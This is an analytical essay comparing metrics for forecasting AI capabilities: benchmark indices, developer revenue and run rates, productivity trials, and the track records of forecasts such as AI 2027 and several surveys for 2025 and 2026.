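The recent trend looks much steeper on Anthropic's version. METR published a graph of those scores in November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the latest growth at 29 points a year, about twice the 14 points a year that Epoch AI gives for the best reasoning models from all developers.

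Much of the difference probably comes from following a single company. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 in November 2025, 4 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, and Fable 5.2 scored 174 a year later. If the older scores still hold, Anthropic's best score rose by 24 points that year while the overall record rose by 20, because Anthropic started the year behind and finished it in the lead.

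*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. This would be a second acceleration, after the one in 2024. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the recent speedup.

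If Mythos was a one-time jump, growth should return to its old rate from a higher level, but if the growth rate changed, scores will keep moving further above the old trend. The assessment rejects a jump alone as the explanation. dprkay suggests that a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well, though this assumes that one of the unnamed models in the graph is a version of Mythos.

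Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The remaining scores cover only a few models over about a year, which is too little data to estimate the new rate reliably.

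## Do revenue and productivity figures forecast capability?

Revenue and productivity figures measure AI's value to its users, but they forecast its capabilities poorly. Revenue mostly follows capability and also depends on prices, competition and the supply of chips. It is more useful for forecasting how much compute developers will be able to afford.

### The case for money

Benjamin Todd prefers revenue to any benchmark because it is the hardest measure to game. A developer can train a model to do well on a particular test, but companies won't keep spending more on AI unless they think it is worth the money. Price can differ from value, though Todd thinks competition from open models makes AI more likely to be underpriced than overpriced.

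Revenue also has a true zero (no sales), so $20 billion is twice as much as $10 billion. An ECI score of 150, by contrast, does not mean that a model is 15% better than one scoring 130.

Gregory Lewis, who questions whether AI progress sped up in 2024, considers economic measures the least bad option because they are close to what people care about and don't require a definition of capability. For example, a doubling of unemployment would obviously matter, while it is hard to say why an ECI of 300 would.

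Lewis has reservations, though. The price customers will pay for an upgrade measures its value to them, not how much more capable the new model is. Subsidised prices can inflate sales, as can deals in which AI companies and their suppliers finance each other. Small differences in quality can also produce large differences in revenue if most customers choose the best product.

### How fast revenue has grown

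Todd added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini because its sales are hard to separate from the rest of Google's. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026.

This acceleration did not require any company to speed up. Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. If Anthropic has 10% of their combined sales and OpenAI grows 3.5-fold, the total grows about fourfold. If they have half each, it grows nearly sevenfold.

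Todd wondered whether Anthropic would keep up its tenfold pace once it had caught up with OpenAI. Its growth has slowed so far, according to quarterly figures from the company's filings reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Equivalent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | 35-fold |
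| Third | $17 billion | 47% | 4.7-fold |

Third-quarter revenue was still about 12 times its level a year earlier. But a forecaster who extended the second quarter's growth would have predicted $28 billion for the third, 1.7 times the actual figure. Todd's longer-run rate of tenfold a year would have given about $21 billion, about a fifth too high.

OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The two companies therefore grew at almost the same rate, and their combined revenue grew about as fast as it had in 2025.

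Anthropic's and OpenAI's annualized revenues have since diverged. Anthropic's rose by $10 billion in October, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and roughly 20% below the company's internal target, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026).

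### Problems with run rates

The run rates that most forecasters rely on are easy to misread, though sales themselves may be hard to fake. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's run rate at $50 billion, when earlier reports had suggested about $70 billion. The higher figure was close to what OpenAI hoped to reach by the end of the year. Forlini notes that OpenAI would not explain how it calculates its run rate.

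The two companies also count sales differently. *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* (董, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud companies such as Amazon, while OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through partners such as Microsoft. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic would record $100 and OpenAI $80. Investors have tried to restate both companies' sales on the same basis but did not have enough information.

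A run rate can be about twice a company's actual revenue for the year without any exaggeration. OpenAI expected 2026 revenue of about $35 billion, half of its year-end target for the run rate. Anthropic had revenue of about $4.6 billion in 2025 and a run rate of over $9 billion at the end of it. Fast growth alone produces a gap of this size. For a company that grows steadily by a factor of G over the year,

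revenue for the year ÷ year-end run rate = (1 − 1/G) ÷ ln G.

Fourfold growth gives 0.54, so revenue for the year is just over half the final run rate. With tenfold growth it is only 39%.

These problems should get smaller. Anthropic went public in November and now has to report revenue under standard accounting rules, and OpenAI plans to go public in 2027.

### What makes revenue rise

Revenue from selling AI is the product of three factors:

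revenue = customers × usage per customer × price per unit of usage

Revenue triples if the number of customers rises 50%, each customer uses four times as much, and the price halves. It also triples if three times as many customers buy the same model in the same amounts at the same price. Revenue alone therefore does not show whether the product improved or the sales force grew.

Price cuts can make revenue grow more slowly than use. Anthropic estimates that lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown about 52% instead of 47%.

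Rising usage is also an ambiguous sign of capability. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* attributes the company's growth to customers running more agents, which take more steps and use more tokens per task. Some of those tokens go to work that earlier models could not do. But an agent that wastes tokens on an easy task also earns its developer more money, at least until the customer switches to a cheaper one.

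Some revenue depends little on a model's capability. OpenAI's advertising business is growing rapidly, for example, but advertisers pay to reach an audience.

A single company's sales depend heavily on how its models compare with those of its rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly to users disliking several versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. OpenAI later had similar trouble with GPT-6.2, which is among the highest-scoring models on the ECI. Several early testers disliked it, and OpenAI's run rate stayed flat. In *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, Landymore (2026) reports that insiders attribute the flat run rate to customers not increasing their spending. A forecaster who used OpenAI's sales to measure AI progress would have concluded that progress had stopped.

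Adding up the sales of all developers removes the effect of customers switching between them, but not the effect of a price war. If every company halves its prices and usage doubles, total revenue stays the same even though people get twice as much work from AI.

A shortage of chips can also hold revenue back. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81-fold. Todd doubted that this could continue, because there was not enough compute to serve the demand. Anthropic later had to buy compute on short contracts that cost significantly more than its long-term ones, which helped push it into an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

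### Does revenue lead or follow?

Revenue has generally followed new capabilities within months, whereas computers took decades to affect productivity. The Information attributes OpenAI's third-quarter rebound to demand for its newer models and business products. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, passed a run rate of $2.5 billion in February, and the company's total run rate reached $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026). That was about five times its level at the end of 2025. This growth followed the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which were much better at long programming tasks than earlier models.

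This timing is suggestive, but new models, sales campaigns and extra chips often arrive together, so we can't know how much Anthropic would have sold in the spring of 2026 with its old models.

Revenue can also rise before capability does, because it pays for the compute that later models need. Anthropic has committed to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to EconoTimes. About $70.7 billion of this is due in the 12 months after September 2026, almost exactly the company's annualized revenue at the end of that month. Unless sales grow, Anthropic will need investors' money to cover its other costs.

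Investor funding weakens the link between revenue and compute. Developers buy compute based on the sales they expect, and investors cover the shortfall as long as they share those expectations. OpenAI, for example, expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, a shortfall larger than its expected revenue for the year.

Investors may be starting to doubt OpenAI, which is struggling to raise $20 billion even after lowering the price of its shares. It still has $130 billion on its balance sheet, so a few bad months won't stop its next training run. A large data centre takes about two years to build, and some contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. A fall in sales today would therefore mainly affect the compute available in 2028 or later.

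To show that revenue helps predict capability, a forecaster would need to find that unexpectedly high sales tend to come before unexpectedly capable models. A few quarters of comparable data are not enough to test this. Revenue is also hard to predict, and forecasters have missed it by about a factor of two.

### METR's trials of productivity

Uplift, the gain in users' output, is closer to capability than revenue is, but it is much harder to measure.

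In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. If the programmers had chosen for themselves, they would have used AI on the tasks that suit it best, which would have made it look more helpful than it is.

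The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They knew their projects very well and were using the models of the time, so the slowdown did not necessarily apply to other programmers. The gap between the time they thought they saved and the measured result is probably the more lasting finding.

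METR began a larger trial later that year, and the results changed.

| Trial | Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning participants | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new participants | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The true gain was probably larger than these later figures because, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains, some programmers declined to take part, or left out tasks they expected AI to speed up. Suppose AI halves the time for five out of ten one-hour tasks and makes no difference to the rest, saving 25% of the total time. If a programmer leaves out three of the tasks that AI would speed up, the measured saving falls to 14%.

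Programmers had also started running several AI agents at once. If three agents each work for an hour on a different task while one person supervises, it is unclear whether each task took that person an hour or 20 minutes. METR now considers this trial design unreliable and is looking for alternatives, such as analysing the transcripts of coding agents.

The two trials give a rough sense of how test results relate to work. For returning participants, AI increased the time per task by 19% in the first trial and reduced it by 18% in the second, so their speed relative to working without AI rose by about 45%. METR's time horizon for the best models rose about fivefold over roughly the same period. The intervals are wide, and two trials can't establish a conversion rate, but relative speed clearly grew much more slowly than the time horizon.

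Surveys give higher numbers. In February 2026, Anthropic's researchers typically estimated that Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity, and the average estimate for Mythos was fourfold. Todd doubts these figures because of the overestimates in METR's first trial, and cites an estimate of about 1.6-fold by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Even a correct figure for researchers' productivity would overstate the effect on AI progress, which also needs compute. Todd estimates that a 1.6-fold gain in labour productivity speeds up progress about 1.2-fold, and Anthropic estimates that a fourfold gain would speed it up less than twofold. Both are consistent with a simple formula in which progress rises with labour to the power of 0.4:

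1.6^0.4 ≈ 1.2 and 4^0.4 ≈ 1.7

The exponent is only an illustration, but it shows why a forecaster should not use a survey figure, or the amount of code each researcher produces, directly in a forecast of capability.

### Tests built from paid work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are meant to measure economically useful work without waiting for companies to adopt AI. Their first results, published about a month apart in autumn 2025, differed widely.

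In GDPval, experts from 44 occupations compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 48% of the time. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural plans and video games. Half the projects took the freelancer more than 11 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best agent, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

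The difference comes mostly from which work is tested and how success is judged. A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, and usually calls for a document, spreadsheet or slides. A Remote Labor Index project may require several kinds of software and dozens of files that fit together, and one serious fault can make it worthless to a client.

Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 2.5% figure doesn't show what they can do now. The top score on GDPval had reached 83% by March, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

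### Employment and productivity in the whole economy

National employment and productivity statistics don't yet show how much AI has changed the economy, because so much else affects them.

When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, interest rates had just risen steeply, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Few companies had built AI into their work by then, so AI could explain more of any later weakness in hiring than of those cuts. But nobody can check how many people companies would have hired without AI.

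Counting the layoffs that companies attribute to AI doesn't solve the problem. The count could be too high, because blaming AI sounds better to investors than blaming falling sales, or too low, because it leaves out jobs that companies never advertise.

Studies that compare similar workers offer better evidence of cause, but they disagree and are now fairly old. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to less exposed occupations. It compared workers within the same company, so a bad year for one employer could not explain the result. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. Both studies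 mostly reflect the effects of chatbots rather than those of today's agents.

Productivity figures are just as hard to interpret. In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in the *Financial Times* that American productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, roughly twice its average over the previous decade. He argued that the benefits of AI were becoming visible. But productivity also rises when companies hire cautiously while demand holds up, and one good year is not unusual.

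AI spending is still too small for its effect to stand out in national productivity figures. Anthropic's and OpenAI's run rates add up to about $131 billion, or 0.4% of an American economy of more than $30 trillion, and some of their customers are abroad. If each dollar spent on their AI saved the buyer three dollars of other costs, the net gain would be about 0.8% of GDP, spread over several years. Routine revisions to the statistics could hide much of that. A new ability would show up in benchmarks and revenue long before its effect was clear in national productivity.

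### How quickly will capability change the economy?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. A hospital, for example, can't use a better model for diagnosis until it has settled who is responsible for mistakes and how doctors will check the results. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, economic figures will for years understate what AI can do, and impressive benchmark results will be a poor guide to when the economy will change.

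Those who expect faster effects argue that sufficiently capable AI will need much less reorganisation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that companies would struggle to integrate chatbots but could easily take on an AI system that worked like a remote employee, joining meetings, reading the company's documents and learning the job as a new recruit does. Todd thinks that if present trends simply continue, they would probably produce something like human-level general AI in three to four years. On this view, economic effects could stay small for a long time and then grow suddenly, so extrapolating them would give no warning.

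Anthropic's 12-fold growth in a year shows that businesses can adopt AI quickly when it fits the way they already work. But much of that growth came from programming, where tests can catch many mistakes and customers are used to changing tools. Kapoor and colleagues' argument implies that growth will slow as sales spread to work that is harder to check, while Aschenbrenner's implies that it will speed up as models need less supervision. A breakdown of revenue by type of work would test these views better than total revenue.

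## Which metric did best when they were tested side by side?

In the most direct comparison so far, the best forecasts of benchmark scores were based on a model's release date, and they were slightly more accurate than those based on its training compute. The comparison left out price and revenue. Among forecasts published for 2025 and 2026, those for revenue were generally too low, while those for benchmark scores were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

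### Training compute against release date

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, ran hindcasts on 38 open-weight models and six benchmarks. The models came out between March 2023 and September 2024, and none was a reasoning model.

Each forecast started from either the release date or the logarithm of training compute, and reached a benchmark score by one of three routes:

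- directly
- through the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one
- through a common factor, the single number that best summarises a model's scores on several benchmarks

Combining two starting points with three routes gives six methods. The common factor serves much the same purpose as the ECI, and earlier research found that it explains about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores.

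The direct route uses one equation:

score = σ(a·x + b)

The other two routes predict the model's general ability first:

ability = c·x + d, then score = σ(e·ability + f)

Here x is the release date or log compute, ability is the Elo rating or the common factor, and σ is the S-shaped function that the ECI also uses. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line for ability to frontier models only, but fitted the S-curve to all the models, which gave them more data on its shape.

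They sorted the models by release date into four groups of roughly equal size. They fitted each method to the earliest group and forecast the second, then used the first two groups to forecast the third and the first three to forecast the fourth.

Before testing the full routes, they checked how well each metric predicts scores when a forecaster already has its value for the new model.

| Metric | RMSE, all models |
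|---|---|
| Common factor | 0.068 |
| Elo rating | 0.080 |
| Log training compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

Scores run from 0 to 1, so an RMSE of 0.068 is a typical error of about 7 percentage points. The common factor had an advantage over the other metrics, because calculating it for a new model requires first running several other benchmarks. Its low error shows that benchmark scores predict one another, but a forecaster looking a year ahead doesn't have those scores.

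The full routes are a fairer test because they start from the date or compute alone. For these routes, Pimpale and colleagues scored only the frontier models.

| Route to the benchmark score | RMSE starting from compute | RMSE starting from date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the common factor | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method used the date to predict the common factor, then used that factor to make the forecast, which was typically off by 8 points. The worst method did the same with compute and Elo, and was off by 20 points.

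Compute forecast better than release date in the first test but worse on both indirect routes, largely because the two tests scored different models. The first test included small models. For example, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 72B came out within days of each other in September 2024, so a forecast based on release date gives them the same score. But the Qwen model used about 144 times as much training compute, and it scored 56% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while the Llama model scored 17%.

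Counting only frontier models excludes most small models. The best models of each period usually have more compute and better training methods than their predecessors. Release date reflects both changes, but compute reflects only the first. For example, Gemma 2 9B, from June 2024, used about half as much compute as Llama 2 70B, from July 2023. It still scored 39% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 24% for Llama 2 70B, and its Elo rating was 97 points higher.

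The two columns are not fully comparable because they cover partly different models. In forecasts from the date, a frontier model is one that no earlier model had beaten, while in forecasts from compute it is one that no model with less compute had beaten. Compute also did slightly better than the date on the direct route.

The samples are small too. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues caution that errors for frontier models are noisy. The benchmark data also have faults. Qwen2.5 72B scored 1% on a mathematics test on which its predecessor had scored 38%, probably because of a grading problem. The gap between 0.082 and 0.095 is therefore too small to show which metric forecasts better. The hindcasts do suggest that when compute is unknown, frontier scores can be forecast from the date with little loss of accuracy.

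### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores on three benchmarks of longer tasks for AI agents. SWE-bench Verified consists of real programming problems, Cybench of tasks from cybersecurity competitions, and RE-Bench of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. On RE-Bench, the code a model starts with scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1.

The forecasts predicted Elo from release date, then benchmark score from Elo. They used Elo even though the common factor had done slightly better in the hindcasts, because nearly every frontier model has an Elo rating, while many lack some of the benchmark scores needed for the common factor. Training compute was not an option because developers no longer disclose it for most frontier models.

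An agent's score depends heavily on its scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and edit files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold that Pimpale and colleagues built, and 62% with the best public scaffold. So they made a low forecast from their own uniform tests and a high one that added the best results from public leaderboards.

The table compares both with the best scores at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI reports them in its review of a forecasting survey for that year.

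| Benchmark | Low forecast | High forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13 |

The high forecast is the right one to compare with results on the first two benchmarks, because developers report scores from scaffolds they have worked hard to improve. It was 6 points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low for Cybench.

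The SWE-bench forecast was more demanding than it looks because it required a single model to match the combined results of all the models Epoch AI had run. Together, those models had solved 87% of the problems.

The Cybench result comes from a slightly different test, in which Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32, so the 16-point miss amounts to about six tasks. Few people had built good scaffolds for Cybench by early 2025, which is probably why even the high forecast was too low.

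The forecast was furthest off on RE-Bench. It implied a gain of 0.22 over the best score in the data, which was 0.51, but the actual gain was 0.62. METR had provided the scores for the forecast and had not put much effort into improving the models' performance. The actual result is also imperfect, because it covers Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a score of 1 around December 2026, a year later than it happened. Their 95% interval included the actual date, but it ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

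Reasoning models may explain the two low forecasts. Almost all the data came from models that did not reason at length, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too conservative for that reason. Their hindcasts could not have revealed the problem, because the leaderboard data ended as the first reasoning models appeared.

These outcomes don't show whether the date was a better starting point for forecasts than compute. Testing this would require matching forecasts based on compute, which the missing disclosures made impossible.

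### What 421 people expected of 2025

We can compare benchmarks and revenue using the survey that Epoch AI reviewed. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly recruited from its own followers, to forecast several measures for the end of 2025. They were more bullish about AI than most people. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Measure | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
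|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

A miss of 20 percentage points can't be compared directly with a miss of $14 billion, so the last column gives the share of 80% intervals that contained the outcome. If people judge their own uncertainty well, that share should be about 80%. It averaged 81% for the five benchmarks and was 58% for revenue. Forecasters were more overconfident about revenue than about any benchmark. The evidence is weaker than it would seem from the number of forecasters, because they all forecast the same six outcomes and only a minority gave intervals.

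The revenue question also started from an outdated figure. Its $4.7 billion baseline included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the correct total for December was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct baseline. The outdated baseline therefore explains about half of the miss on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold.

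The nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it. Combining the two groups produced a more accurate forecast than either group's. The scores also aren't fully comparable, because OpenAI measured the 24% and Epoch AI measured the final 40.7%, and Epoch AI's measurements tend to be stricter.

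Some people expected developers to withhold high Cybench scores because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. Others assumed the tasks were too hard and didn't extrapolate the existing trend.

The forecasters and the statistical model of Pimpale and colleagues made similar errors, predicting too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench. On RE-Bench the forecasters were far closer, predicting 1.1 compared with the model's 0.73. Many of them answered after o3 was announced and could account for reasoning models, which the statistical model could not.

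Other outcomes outside the tests were also harder to predict. Forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise to "high" its rating of the risk that its models could help create biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from on such questions, which would also help explain the error in the revenue forecast.

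### AI 2027 and its scorecard

AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. It includes numerical predictions for compute, benchmarks, revenue and uplift, and the accuracy of those predictions gives another way to compare the metrics.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the organisation's own AI 2027 scenario with events up to the end of 2025. It grades each measure by its actual pace as a percentage of the predicted pace. The overall grade was about 65%.

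| Measure | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Seven separate predictions | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| Benchmarks | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Time horizon (80% success) | A central path from the project's forecasting model | 104% of the predicted pace |
| Revenue | $18 billion a year for OpenAI | About $20 billion |
| Company value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
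| Uplift in AI research | About the same growth, but from a higher starting level | 17% of the predicted pace |

The time-horizon grade depends on which prediction it is measured against. The scenario's original graph, which contained an error, showed faster growth, and the grade falls to 66% against it.

The low grade for uplift is misleading. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explain that uplift rose about as fast as they had expected but from a lower level. Suppose they had predicted a rise from 1.4 to 1.8, and the true rise was from 1.05 to 1.45. Both are increases of 0.4, but measured from the mistaken starting level of 1.4, uplift rose by only 0.05, an eighth of the prediction. The AI Futures Project set its starting level before METR published the trial in which AI slowed programmers down.

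The overall grade also depends on how much weight compute gets. The 65% is an average across categories, while counting all 15 predictions equally gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern compute and most of those were on pace. The AI Futures Project prefers the lower figure because it is most uncertain about how much capability a given amount of compute will produce.

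An older forecast went wrong at that step. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would be able to afford enough compute to train AI with transformative effects. A later review, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that she was close on developers' spending and the price of compute. But she had expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the review put the actual rate at 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies the value of each unit of compute by 3.7 and the second by 243.

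Cotra's rate came mainly from the AlexNet study by Hernandez and Brown, which found a 44-fold gain over seven years. That is about 72% a year, which she rounded down. AlexNet was also an easy target by 2019, and later research found much faster progress on harder tasks. A forecast of compute alone would have looked very accurate, but a capability forecast based on the same numbers would have greatly underestimated progress.

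*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) graded AI 2027 again later in 2026 and put the pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's, or about 75%. Part of the improvement over the earlier grading comes from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had done badly, and the compute predictions for late 2025.

Revenue has moved further ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, which had the leading company reaching $55 billion a year in 2026. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion by the end of October. So people can forecast revenue reasonably well in some cases, although AI 2027 could use more recent figures because it came out several months after the AI Digest survey opened.

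### Three metrics for the same milestone

The Q2.5 update also uses three metrics to forecast one event, which it calls Automated Coder. This is when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

The simplest of the three methods assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra output due to AI, grows exponentially:

time to milestone = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

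Kokotajlo puts current uplift for programmers at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed at 20. This gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months. A current uplift of 1.2, close to the top of the range he takes from METR's later trial, would give 33 months, and the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff survey would give 13.

The other two methods extrapolate time horizons and revenue. All three gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he takes as a reason for somewhat more confidence. This agreement is weak evidence because he chose the inputs to all three by judgement. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views.

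Their revenue method relies on a link between two metrics that later data can test. They found that the leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The ECI record was 161 when they published and reached 174 in November, a rise that should mean 7.4 times as much revenue. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by less than half in the third quarter, and its run rate rose by only $10 billion in October. The rule has done poorly so far, though it may recover some of this gap because customers have had little time to respond to the newest model. The researchers had expected revenue growth to slow, and they name several causes of growth that the rule leaves out, such as the share of compute a company uses to serve customers.

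### Forecasts for 2026

Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, yet her revenue forecast of $17 billion was almost as far off as the median forecast. She published new forecasts for the end of 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Others have since measured the metrics in three of them.

| Measure | Central forecast | 20th to 80th percentile | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI record | 169 | Not given | 174 |
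| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion | About $131 billion without xAI |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | No reliable figure above 16 hours |

The ECI forecast was a little too low. At 15.5 points a year, the record would have risen from Gemini 3 Pro's 154 in November 2025 to 169 in early November 2026. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 at about that time. The 5-point difference equals about four months of progress at the old rate.

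Revisions to the index could account for some of those points. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but Mantell and Stewart's October newsletter lists it at 166. Checking Cotra's forecast exactly would require the version of the index she used.

An overall score can also hide differences between skills. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Astra had the highest overall score at the time, so correctly forecasting that score would not have shown which model was best at programming.

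The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.2, much closer than the year before. Its range was wide, and the outcome fell well inside it.

Nobody can properly score the forecast of time horizons. Cotra had warned that METR would need new tasks to measure time horizons of even 24 hours, and Kinniment and colleagues still say the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. AI 2027 is even harder to score because its central path reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026.

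A forecaster can predict an index well and still misjudge particular abilities. Cotra's ECI forecast missed by only a few months. She also listed five things that AI would probably still be unable to do by the end of 2026, and expected to be right about four. One was writing a paper from scratch that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science would publish. That prediction looks wrong, given the groundbreaking mathematics that OpenAI's models have since produced.

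A larger survey suggests that people were slow to accept the faster trend in time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and 3 among the public.

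The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months, which matches the trend since 2019. If the horizon instead doubled every 4.2 months, as it did from o1 to GPT-5 in METR's results, it would reach 6 hours by the end of the year.

The same experts gave 2030 as their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours. Growth from 3.4 hours at one doubling every seven months would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, so the two answers seem consistent only if progress slows sharply.

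AI Digest is also running a survey for 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) says the survey asks about uplift as well as benchmark scores and revenue. The survey's results should show whether people forecast uplift better or worse than the other two, if someone can measure uplift well enough to score the answers.

### Can public data settle the question?

Public data can't yet show whether compute forecasts frontier capability better than the date does. Costa found only seven systems with both a training-compute estimate and a METR time horizon, which is too few to divide into earlier models for fitting and later models for testing.

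Compute figures are missing for most of the closed systems in his audit, including all those from 2026, which matter most for testing whether compute still predicts capability. If a forecaster leaves these systems out, the test mainly covers the period before the link between compute and capability weakened.

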